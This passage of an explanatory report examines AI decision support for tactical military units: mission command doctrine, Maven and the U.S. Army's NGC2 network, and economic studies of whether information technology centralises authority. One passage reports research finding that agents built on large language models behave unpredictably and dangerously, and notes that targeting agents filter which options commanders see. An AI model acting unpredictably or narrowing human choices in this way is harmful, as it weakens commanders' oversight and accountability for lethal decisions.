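# AI decision support for tactical units: delegated authority, commander's intent and the risk of fragmented command

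## What does a commander delegate, and what does AI change?

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and interpret data, and to propose or help carry out decisions that a person makes. The best-known American system, Maven Smart System, matured in a large headquarters, the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Armed forces are now giving similar tools to the tactical edge, the units in or near contact with the enemy, roughly battalion and below, which often have poor communications. A captain with such a tool may see more, compare more plans and decide sooner than captains used to. It is a separate and much older question whether the captain's decisions still serve the purpose of the colonel and the general above. Armies have argued for two centuries over how much subordinates should decide for themselves, and most of the vocabulary in the present debate comes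 from that argument.

### Who commands whom

An echelon is a level in the chain of command. In most Western armies, a lieutenant leads a platoon of a few dozen soldiers. Three or four platoons make a company, and several companies make a battalion of some hundreds of soldiers under a lieutenant colonel. Above the battalion are the brigade (a few thousand soldiers), the division (ten thousand or more) and the corps (two or more divisions). These sizes vary a good deal between armies. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how its officers should command, says that the higher the echelon, the more time its commander should spend on future operations and the broader the commander's guidance should be.

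The U.S. Army distinguishes command from control. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment, and it always belongs to a person rather than a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander wants, largely through directions, reports, measurements and the flow of information up, down and sideways. A staff can do much of the controlling, and software can take over some of it, but command, in the Army's account, "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Usage differs somewhat between countries. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine in which control is itself a kind of authority, covering only part of what a subordinate unit does.

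Authority, responsibility and accountability are also distinct. Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. Responsibility is the duty to complete an assigned task and look after the people and equipment that go with it. Accountability means answering to a superior for how one used one's authority. If a battalion commander lets a company commander choose when to counterattack, the company commander gains the authority to choose and must account to the battalion commander for the choice. The battalion commander keeps full responsibility for the counterattack and must answer to brigade if it fails, even if the first news of it arrived when it was half over.

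A commander delegates decisions, and should also delegate the means to carry them out, but remains accountable for the outcome. Software that suggests when to launch the counterattack has no authority and cannot be held accountable, so it does not formally change this arrangement. It can change how the company commander reaches the decision, how quickly, and how much the battalion commander knows at the time.

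### Mission command

In mission command, superiors set the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act. Accounts of it usually start with 14 October 1806, when the French beat two Prussian armies, although the Prussians had equal numbers at Jena and clearly superior numbers at Auerstedt. *Mission Command* (Ochs, 2020) attributes much of the result to how each side commanded. Prussian officers waited for orders. Napoleon had divided his army into corps that could fight alone for several days, and he wanted their commanders to act without orders when they could see what he intended.

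The Prussian reformers concluded that events in war always outrun the plan, and that officers needed the habit of judging for themselves. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, turned this into a working method in which commanders issue only the essential orders, state the main objective, and leave tactical detail to the people on the spot. He also argued that a commander who keeps stepping in takes over other people's work, makes them less effective, and ends up with more tasks than he can do. The German army wrote the approach, known as *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888. Historians still dispute how consistently even the German army practised it.

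American and British forces long preferred central planning and detailed orders. They turned towards the German model in the 1970s and 1980s, when NATO faced larger Soviet forces and expected a battle too fast for headquarters to direct. Commander's intent entered the U.S. Army's main operations manual in 1982, though an American regulation of 1905 had already advised that an order should stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan prompted another round of rewriting, which ended with the manual of July 2019, apparently still the current edition. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) attributes this rewriting to the failure of centralised control to keep up with events in those wars.

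The 2019 manual rests mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order states the result and leaves the method to the recipient. Disciplined initiative means that subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then act on their own to achieve what the commander wanted, and report when they can. Before departing from the plan, they should weigh whether the benefit outweighs the risk of desynchronising the whole operation and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. They ask first if there is time, but if they are in doubt and the opportunity is about to vanish, they act, provided they stay within the intent.

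The test about desynchronising is the difficult one, because it requires a company commander to know what other units are doing and which of them depend on the company staying where it is. A commander under fire often knows neither. The doctrine partly allows for this by varying the level of control. Commanders keep tight control when breaching an obstacle, landing troops by helicopter or crossing a river, because these operations require many units to act in a fixed order. A pursuit requires much less of this coordination, and tight control there wastes opportunities.

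In 2022, NATO raised mission command from one important component of its command philosophy to the philosophy of the whole alliance, but practice remains uneven. Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders for *Multinational Mission Command* and found that alliance commanders lack some of the means national armies use to establish the doctrine. Ochs sent questionnaires to 22 officers, most of them German. They agreed that their armies define mission command similarly, but most reported that its application near the front differs greatly. Officers described American-influenced headquarters that order small details down to the lowest level and require repeated briefings before approving subordinates' plans. An American respondent said the U.S. military was really trying but sometimes found the philosophy hard to implement.

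Ochs used the German understanding as the standard and gave it to every respondent beforehand, so the Germans' good results are not very surprising. The other finding, that armies with nearly the same doctrine write very different orders, is better supported because several earlier studies also reached it.

### The parts of an intent statement

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. American doctrine wants commanders to write it themselves, to deliver it face to face if possible, and to keep it so brief that soldiers two echelons down can remember it without the paper. Armies disagree about what goes in between purpose and end state. The Australian version has the method there. The American one has key tasks, the significant things that the force as a whole must do, with no unit named.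 An invented example for a battalion, in the Australian form, might run:

> **Purpose:** Keep the enemy away from the bridge until the division has crossed.
> **Method:** Delay them along the ridge, giving up ground slowly, and keep one company free to counterattack.
> **End state:** The division is across, we still hold the bridge, and the battalion can still fight.

If the enemy ignores the ridge and comes along the river bank, the method becomes useless. A company commander who remembers only the method stays on the ridge, while one who understands the purpose moves to cover the bridge, tells the neighbouring company, and reports. The end state adds that the battalion should not destroy itself to gain another ten minutes, a limit the purpose alone would not set.

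Intent statements also vary by country. According to research that Ochs reviews, American statements tend to include a lot of detail from the plan. British ones give objectives in general terms with some explicit limits, and German ones outline the operation in broad phases and give its purpose and end state. The more method an intent statement contains, the less of it still applies when the situation changes. But with too little method, two units may pursue the same purpose in ways that conflict. Experiments have tested how well officers understand such statements.

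### What the software does

There is no agreed definition of a military AI decision support system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the most usable description. It identifies six functions that such a system performs.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in sensor reports, imagery, unit positions, orders and other data, and links them | Connects a new data feed to existing reports during an operation |
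| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's job | Shows an air defender the possible threats and the units free to intercept them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | An officer on watch arranges a screen around one task |
| Automate | Carries out the steps that follow a decision | Sends a fire order to an artillery unit once a person has approved it |
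| Share | Passes all or part of its data to other authorised users | Puts the most important items first on a weak link |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Passes a target to the artillery's own control software without retyping |

Several of these tasks are clerical, as is a good part of the benefit. In the two cases that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, ammunition supply and the planning of air strikes, the main obstacle was getting access to the data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that each unit keeps in its own way. Sharing this data supports what soldiers call the common operational picture, the display of where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing.

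Generating and automating more directly affect command authority, the recognised right to decide and give orders, even though a person still makes the decision. A system that offers a platoon leader three courses of action, or possible plans, has left out all the others. A system that sends an order as soon as the leader approves it removes the minutes in which a superior might have heard of it and objected.

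With decision support, a person chooses the target or approves the plan. An autonomous weapon, as the U.S. Defense Department's directive defines it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That capability predates the current wave of AI. In the 1980s, American air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switched that mode on. In practice, the distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on whether the person really makes the decision. If an officer approves every suggestion within two seconds, the system is much closer to an autonomous weapon.

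Opinions differ on how much of this mission command can absorb. Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, and Kwon, an Army general, argue that AI will augment mission command and leave its principles intact. They expect soldiers will eventually give a swarm of drones an objective, a purpose and some limits, much as a commander now does with a platoon leader. They set a demanding condition, which is that the algorithm and the soldier share reference points of the kind human officers acquire through years of common schooling and exercises.

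Hepworth and colleagues propose that a commander should delegate authority, through intent, to a subordinate that may be a human or a machine. But their own comparison of national doctrines identifies mutual trust as the one widely shared principle that does not apply to machines. A commander can gain confidence in a machine's behaviour, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. On accountability, they argue that human decisions always lead up to the use of such a system, so there is always a chain of people responsible. Even if that is true, it does not settle which of those people should answer for a particular bad decision. The problem is milder for decision support, because the subordinate who receives the authority is still an officer.

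### Tempo

The main argument for putting these tools near the front is speed. John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel, described fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A company commander sees vehicles on a road (observe), works out that they are trying to get behind the company (orient), chooses to block them with one platoon (decide), and gives the order (act). The enemy responds, and the cycle starts again. Tempo is how fast a force completes these cycles relative to its enemy. The faster side keeps putting the other in situations that its last decision did not allow for.

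AI decision support can shorten every step of the decision cycle. It speeds up observation by ingesting data, helps with orienting and deciding by generating assessments and options, and shortens the path from decision to action through automation. But an army runs many cycles at once, at different speeds. In a hypothetical case where four companies each complete a cycle every ten minutes and their battalion headquarters completes one every hour, the companies make 24 decisions for each one at battalion. If the company cycle drops to two minutes and the battalion's stays the same, the companies make 120.

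Headquarters can use AI too, so the gap need not widen. But headquarters must still wait for reports from several units and reconcile what they want, and faster companies don't shorten that work. The American process for planning air strikes is an extreme case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle, with only a few aircraft held in reserve for urgent targets. They think AI could shorten the cycle greatly. Until it gets shorter, a company that changes its plan every few minutes may be relying on aircraft whose tasks were set days earlier.

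In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose keeping the levels of command in touch by having AI condense the field data that goes up the chain and distil the guidance that comes down. They regard the difference in what each level knows as a defining feature of mission command rather than a fault. However, a summary may leave out the detail that would have made a superior call a halt.

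### Acting alone and acting apart

A misaligned local action follows from a unit's own goal, score or advice but works against the higher commander's purpose. A unit can take one without being foolish or disobeying orders. Fragmented command is the wider condition in which each unit acts for its own reasons and the units' actions no longer fit together or serve one purpose.

Scattering units does not always fragment command. In July 1943, high winds blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones in Sicily, where they were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Small groups attacked whatever was near them, cutting communication lines and ambushing patrols, and the most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. The U.S. Army chose this episode to promote initiative. The scattered attacks worked partly because almost any damage behind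 the beaches helped the landing, so no group had to know what the others were doing.

The Israeli campaign in Sinai in 1956 was a different kind of task. Moshe Dayan, who commanded it, described how he could point to the Suez Canal on the map, name a unit's axis of advance, forbid requests for more men, arms or vehicles during the fighting, and demand arrival within 48 hours. Such a short order sets an objective and a deadline, but not what brigades must do to support one another. On one occasion an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan had left himself almost no way to influence the battle, and he later wrote that with so much improvisation and no strong control, the army's capacity for misadventure had been "limitless".

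Some of the misadventure was lethal. TIME, reviewing Dayan's diary of the campaign, reported that Israeli tanks carried no markings and that Israeli gunners knocked out eight of their own in five minutes. Firing first at an unknown tank makes sense for a gunner protecting his own unit, but here the force as a whole lost eight tanks because of it.

Israel still took Sinai within days. Janda (2023) notes in *Battle of Sinai* that it had some 45,000 troops against Egypt's 30,000, with French air strikes in support, and that the other half of Egypt's force had redeployed to meet an expected Anglo-French attack. Against a stronger enemy, the idle brigade might have mattered far more. A common operational picture might also have helped by marking the tanks as friendly and showing that the brigade was standing still. But the brigade's commander could not have learned from it whether to join the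 fight or keep driving for the canal, and Dayan's order, with its 48 hours, pointed towards the canal.

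## What AI tools have reached tactical units?

Dayan's gunners lacked a display that marked friendly tanks. Of all the new software, that display is what soldiers near the front are now most likely to have. The tools that propose targets and compare plans are still mostly in headquarters. The U.S. Army publishes more than most forces about what it has, and its position in December 2026 is roughly this:

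| Echelon | In service | Arriving or on trial | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant command (a top U.S. headquarters for a region or function) | Maven Smart System | Agent Network, software that prepares options for commanders | |
| Corps | Maven, at XVIII Airborne Corps | New network software at I Corps; radios and servers at III Armored Corps | The full new network in four corps by 2032 |
| Division and brigade | Stopgap radios, antennas and map software in three divisions and one more brigade | The full new network in the 4th Infantry Division, part of it in the 25th | The full new network in 11 divisions by 2032 |
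| Battalion and company | Handheld devices that show positions | Tablets running the new network's applications | AI matched to each echelon's decisions |
| Platoon and below | Some of the same handhelds | Some of the same tablets | Smart glasses through which a soldier directs an AI agent |

### Maven at headquarters

Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, is chiefly a targeting tool. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used it with data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models pick out possible targets in live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each one. The operator selects a target, sees which weapons nearby could strike it, and compares them by factors such as time to strike, without leaving the screen.

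XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. In Maven's best-known result, also from 2022, 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute the figure to an analysis by their own centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

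The comparison is between the staff of two targeting operations nineteen years apart, not between two teams working through the same targets with and without Maven. Drones, satellites and networks also improved in those years, so the software can't account for the whole reduction, and a headcount does not show how many of the targets were correct. Still, a hundredfold cut is so large that the software probably explains a good part of it.

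By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, according to the director of the U.S. agency that analyses satellite imagery. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences, and according to news reports, Maven played a large part in that year's campaign against Iran. This doesn't show that it has reached far down the chain of command, because 20,000 people would fill only a division or two, and these users are spread across all the U.S. armed forces. Many units have also been acquiring AI tools on their own, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider good for rapid innovation but a challenge for coordination and control.

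### The U.S. Army's new network

The Army's programme for getting such software to companies and platoons is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. *Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes its four layers. Transport is the radios and satellite links, and infrastructure is the servers and cloud storage. The data layer gives every program one common source of information, and the application layer is what the soldier sees. The Army requested $3.3 billion for NGC2 for fiscal year 2026, of which nearly $3 billion was for transport and infrastructure and $355 million was for data and applications, where most of the AI is.

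An earlier stopgap, C2 Fix, has reached the 25th Infantry Division, the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions and a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. It includes handheld devices, antennas that small drones lift to extend radio range, and commercial map software.

The Army began its NGC2 trials in 2025 with two versions. The defence company Anduril led one with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led the other with the 25th in Hawaii. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a single data layer for both (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, 2026), and Lockheed is now helping to install it. Army officials told GAO that they want every unit to have the same data even where units choose different software. That would remove one source of disagreement between neighbouring units, but different programs could still recommend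 different things based on the same reports.

The largest trial, Project Convergence Capstone 6, took place at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Nearly 9,000 soldiers from six brigades carried out more than 2,000 fire missions over ten days, according to *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026), published by AFCEA, a military communications association. A company commander and leaders of smaller units used NGC2 devices to coordinate with their units. At the previous year's event, a platoon sergeant described sharing images with other soldiers and getting an immediate reply, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*.

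Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that "the common visualization", meaning the common operational picture, had worked best, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on a reporter's four days at the trial, describes similar views at the tactical level, where troops valued the live location tracking and certain applications that use AI. They also complained of overheating equipment, dropped connections and applications that did not show all the data they needed.

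On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale, although Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in the same announcement (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The rollout since then has been partial. III Armored Corps was getting only the transport and infrastructure layers, with data and applications to follow later (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is to get all four layers, starting with software. In October the Army awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million for a year's work on applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

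The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the network by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO found that the Army had no schedule showing which units would get it each year after 2027, and no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost. The 4th Infantry Division's set alone costs more than $1 billion. An American company commander outside the first few divisions will probably wait years for the network.

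### Security and staffing

In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, warned in an internal memo that the NGC2 prototype was a very high risk. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 flaws each that still needed assessment. An intruder might therefore have stayed in the system unnoticed.

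Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing such faults. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) gives some support to that view. It reports that by the following summer the Army was scanning every application before and during use, and that its monitoring tools had automatically quarantined one that behaved oddly. Quarantining an application can also leave a unit without a tool it relies on in the middle of an operation. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pressed the companies to change it.

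Training people is harder than updating the tools. *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reported in November that many units aren't built to do so. A War on the Rocks account of an Army exercise describes staff who had never trained on the data tools and did not want to learn them during the exercise. "I don't have time to figure out a new tool," one officer said. The Army has opened a data operations centre for units with data or connection problems, which its director compares to the 911 emergency number. A division staff can use such a service, but it is hard to imagine a platoon leader calling it under fire. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

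### How much faster?

Nearly all the speed figures for NGC2 come from people with a stake in it. After soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions in Colorado in 2025, Anduril advertised that the crew with its software fired "in seconds" while the crew with the old equipment struggled with delays.

Officers have given more specific numbers. Before a strike, a cell at division headquarters makes sure that the airspace is clear, friendly soldiers are out of the way and a weapon is ready. Major Walt Ange, who runs this cell in the 4th Infantry Division, told The Washington Times (2025) that the work now took seconds, when it could previously take as long as 20 minutes. AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* reports that, after the July trial, Ellis gave a processing time of under four minutes per target and said one command-post leader had seen a 60%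 increase in the volume of fires. The two officers' times are compatible if Ange was timing only the clearance and Ellis the whole process, but neither gave enough detail to be certain. Ellis gave no earlier processing time for comparison. He attributed the 60% increase to better targeting and use of data, but added that the leader who saw it did not know exactly why it had happened.

The Army's test command has evaluated several of the trials. GAO's summary of the command's findings from an exercise in January and February 2026 covers whether each layer functioned but does not mention time saved. No published test of NGC2 appears to have timed the same task with and without the software.

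The officers' figures also measure only how quickly a strike request passes through the system, and much of that process takes place at headquarters. The time saved there does not help a company commander choose faster between the ridge and the river bank. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that artillery with faster targeting soon runs out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up as well. A battery that fires at every target it can now process may have nothing left for the division's highest-priority target.

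### Ukraine, NATO and China

Ukraine's Delta is the main wartime example of shared data reaching small units. It grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer drone-reconnaissance group, and the Ukrainian government approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. Delta runs in the cloud, and soldiers open it on an ordinary laptop, tablet or phone. Drone crews, sensors and observers add what they find to a live map that small units and senior headquarters can both read. Headquarters can also watch live drone video, and officials use the same kind of footage to confirm hits for Ukraine's points scheme. Ukraine began with devices its soldiers already had, whereas the U.S. Army is buying an expensive network and putting applications on it. Much of the public information on Delta's performance comes from the Ukrainian government, so it needs the same caution as the American figures.

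NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations, so this tool also went to a senior headquarters. The same year, the British Army tried an experimental targeting network, Asgard, with troops in Estonia. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that China is experimenting with AI decision support at both the strategic and the tactical level, but such experiments are not evidence that Chinese battalions have the tools in service.

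### Agents that propose targets and plans

An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as searching databases, comparing the results and drafting a recommendation. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the U.S. Defense Department now calls itself, announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The announcement involved the Pacific, Southern and European Commands, which are far above tactical units. The department stressed that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. But the agents do filter which developments become options, and a commander who gets those options within seconds has little time to look for the ones they missed.

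*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported continuing concern about the power and governance of AI agents. Part of that concern is reliability, as a growing body of research has found that agents built on well-known large language models behave in unpredictable and dangerous ways even in harmless settings, according to *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (Defense One, 2026). The startup, Edgerunner AI, offers a different kind of agent called WarClaw, which former operators trained on actual military tasks. WarClaw is part of a trend towards smaller models that give users more control, but a smaller model with military training will not necessarily behave more predictably.

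Agents that help with planning are at an earlier stage. COA-GPT ("COA" stands for "course of action") is an Army research testbed in which soldiers and AI draw up plans together. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a researcher named Marathe says that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle. The testbed therefore lets leaders at several echelons express their intent by drawing on a shared map as well as by writing. Commanders have always found it hard to make their intent clear to human subordinates, and AI agents lack the military education those subordinates have.

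AGAMOTTO is an experiment in squad planning. For the individual soldier, there is so far only a company's idea. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the head of the startup Rivet envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent, which in turn commands robots and drones. The agent would then have a role something like a sergeant's in the chain of command, but no sergeant would be accountable for its actions.

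Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian said in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the Army was still determining which AI capabilities each echelon requires, from corps to company and below. The Army hopes to learn this from the two divisions' trials.

### What limits the tools at the edge

The largest AI models run in data centres, so a unit that loses its link also loses the model. It can carry a computer that runs a smaller model, but that adds weight and needs electricity and cooling. Joe Welch, the official in charge of the Army's command-and-control purchases, said that data and applications for higher echelons are easier to provide than the radios and computers that units need lower down. The July heat exposed weaknesses in NGC2's power supply, and some soldiers kept their antennas working by covering them with T-shirts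 soaked in iced water. Computing capacity is also scarce further from the front. According to AFCEA, Chiulli, who now oversees the Army's information technology, has described leaders joking that they must come to him for tokens, the units in which AI use is counted.

Radio links are also dangerous to use. Lawrence notes that in Ukraine even a very small signal can bring an attack by drones or other weapons within minutes. A company that wants to stay hidden may have to stop transmitting, and then its position on everyone else's map becomes out of date. The enemy can also jam the link. NGC2 can send data by several routes, including private 5G networks, satellites and ground radio, so that one can replace another.

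How well this works under attack is uncertain. The Army's evaluators found the links resilient in early 2026 but had not stressed them fully, and they postponed work on the data layer under simulated jamming and poor connections until later events. After the July trial, Welch said that connectivity had stayed strong under persistent interference. But soldiers at the same trial told DefenseScoop that connection problems were fairly frequent, and Axios reported that some had temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. The network may well have held while individual tablets dropped out, but a platoon leader depends on one tablet and may not notice that its map has stopped updating, since it can look as though nobody has moved.

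Even with power and a good link, the tool may have little data to use, because much planning information is still kept in the unit spreadsheets that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. A human planner who finds no ammunition figure for the next battalion can call and ask. Software can work around the missing figure only if its designers planned for that; otherwise, it may recommend an attack that relies on guns that have no ammunition.

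## Does AI push decisions down the chain of command or pull them up?

A network that shows a company commander every nearby friendly unit also shows that company to the division commander. The company commander can use the display to decide without asking anyone, and the division commander can use it to overrule that decision a minute later. Much of the disagreement about AI and mission command comes from writers who consider only one of these uses.

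AI may push decisions down the chain of command by giving junior commanders analysis they once had to request from above. A captain who had to ask brigade whether a bridge would carry tanks can now get the answer from software and cross. AI may also pull decisions up by speeding up reporting. Referral, which means sending a decision up to a higher commander, used to be slow, and the situation had often changed by the time a colonel understood it. Live video and automatic position reports make referral quick, but they also let the colonel step in when nobody has asked.

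*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the two effects with civilian jobs. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments, but now that communication is easy, many have become spokespeople. With medical information at hand, nurses can now diagnose complaints that used to need a doctor.

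A theory that Garicano published in 2000 underlies the examples. Frontline workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to a manager. They should learn to solve a kind of problem if the time each question takes, multiplied by how often the problem comes up, exceeds the time needed to learn it. Suppose a problem comes up five times a day and each question takes ten minutes of a superior's time, for a total of 50 minutes. If keeping a junior leader able to solve it takes the equivalent of 30 minutes a day, the junior leader should decide. If better communications cut each question to two minutes, asking takes only ten minutes a day, and the superior should decide. If software then cuts the time needed to know the answer to five minutes a day, the decision returns to the junior leader.

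### Evidence from firms

Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The managers did not know their answers were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well each firm was doing. The researchers then matched the answers with records of each firm's software. They used enterprise resource planning (ERP), which joins orders, stocks, machine failures and finances in one live system, as a proxy for easier access to information, and company intranets as a proxy for easier communication.

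Plants with ERP scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on their managers' autonomy, and plants with an intranet scored about 0.19 lower. On the shop floor, workers had more freedom to set their own pace and tasks in plants with design and manufacturing software. Intranets seemed to reduce that freedom, but this result could be due to chance.

These differences are small. The researchers calculate that raising the share of firms with ERP from 34% to about 54% would increase the average plant manager's autonomy by only 0.04 standard deviations. They consider this substantial because the share of graduates in the workforce would have to rise by 38% to have the same effect. But that may only mean that education is also weakly related to autonomy.

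Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. To check, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt the software, for reasons that probably had little to do with how they were run. This comparison also linked ERP to more autonomy, but the estimated effect, though much larger, was imprecise.

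The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the study. Both technologies should have increased autonomy if they simply made it easier for plants to coordinate with each other, or reduced it if they simply let headquarters see more.

*Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023), a later and larger study of more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants, found that better information can also move authority up. Plants that made more use of predictive analytics (software that forecasts from data) had less authority delegated to local managers, more central control over what data they gathered, and smaller management payrolls. An earlier version, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, compared 2010 with 2015 and found that plants that increased their use of analytics also became more efficient, with lower inventories and larger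 shipments.

The most likely explanation for the difference is who used the analysis. Plant managers used ERP to get facts they previously had to ask for, while headquarters used predictive analytics to get forecasts about plants it previously had to ask about. Predictive analytics is also closer to today's military AI than the ERP systems of 2006 were, so an army should probably give the later study more weight. A model by the economists Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, described by Knowledge at Wharton, offers that study some theoretical support. In the model, firms that are already centralised are more likely to automate work inside their divisions, contrary to the common view that automation empowers lower-level managers.

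Even where local staff keep their authority, better analysis may not improve their decisions. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, evaluated two algorithms in an inspections department. Both predicted much better than the existing method, but outcomes did not improve. Inspectors often overrode the algorithms, partly to serve other goals of the organisation.

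### From factories to armies

Most of the firms' decisions could be made slowly. A plant manager can wait a day for permission to hire someone with little harm, but a platoon leader who waits two minutes may lose the platoon. Superiors therefore need much faster communication to make tactical decisions themselves than to make budget decisions. Live drone video of the kind Ukraine uses is now fast enough.

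In battle, radio detection and jamming can also make it much harder or more dangerous to ask a superior a question, and this can happen within an afternoon. Garicano's rule then favours local decision, but junior leaders can't acquire the knowledge and the habit of deciding that quickly. If they have spent years asking because it was easy, they will be poorly prepared to decide alone when they can no longer ask.

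Armies also tend to buy both kinds of technology together, as the U.S. Army is doing with NGC2. If the effects that Bloom and colleagues found simply added up, they would almost exactly cancel out, so the order of delivery could matter. Because III Armored Corps gets radios and servers before applications, the evidence from factories suggests it would become more centralised in the meantime. Nobody appears to have checked whether it has.

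Generative AI, the kind that writes plans and answers questions, brings a complication that ERP did not. Its mistakes look just like its correct answers, so somebody who knows the subject must check them. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, built this into a version of Garicano's theory. In their model, the effect depends on whose work the software does:

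| Where the AI works | What it does | Military equivalent | Knowledge that junior staff need |
|---|---|---|---|
| With juniors, automating | Does the task, and the junior checks it | Drafts a platoon's plan | More |
| With juniors, assisting | Extends what the junior can do | Helps a platoon leader compare routes | Less |
| With experts, automating | Answers questions before they reach an expert | Answers a captain in place of brigade staff | Less |
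| With experts, assisting | Helps the expert answer faster | Helps brigade staff find an answer | Less |

In all four cases, the number of juniors per expert falls at first and rises only when the AI gets better. This is a theoretical result about profit-seeking firms, but it gives a reason to doubt that a battalion commander with new AI tools can immediately supervise more companies. For a while, those companies may need more of the commander's attention.

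Xu and colleagues warn firms against cutting layers of management in advance, since this creates bottlenecks just when experts have more to check. Armies, however, may have to shrink their headquarters so that they survive, before the software is good enough to replace the people who leave. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* quotes Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, who said in 2024 that an American-style command post would survive only minutes on the Ukrainian front. Matei and Reed likewise argue that large staffs make headquarters vulnerable, and expect AI agents to reduce the number of support staff that senior officers need.

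### Two units and a headquarters

Whether a decision should move up or down the chain of command can partly be calculated. Economists have studied the question since 1972, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published the founding work of team theory, which deals with groups whose members share a goal but have different information. A model with only two units shows the main trade-off.

Imagine two companies advancing on either side of a road. Each company *i* chooses an action *a*ᵢ, which here is how far forward it goes compared with the plan. The best distance for its own ground and the enemy in front of it is *θ*ᵢ. These local conditions are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A gap between the companies is also dangerous, because the enemy can drive through it. The joint loss is:

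> (*a*₁ − *θ*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *θ*₂)² + *δ*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

The first two terms measure the loss from acting against local conditions, and the last measures the loss from failing to coordinate. *δ* represents the need to coordinate, which is low for a pursuit and high for a river crossing.

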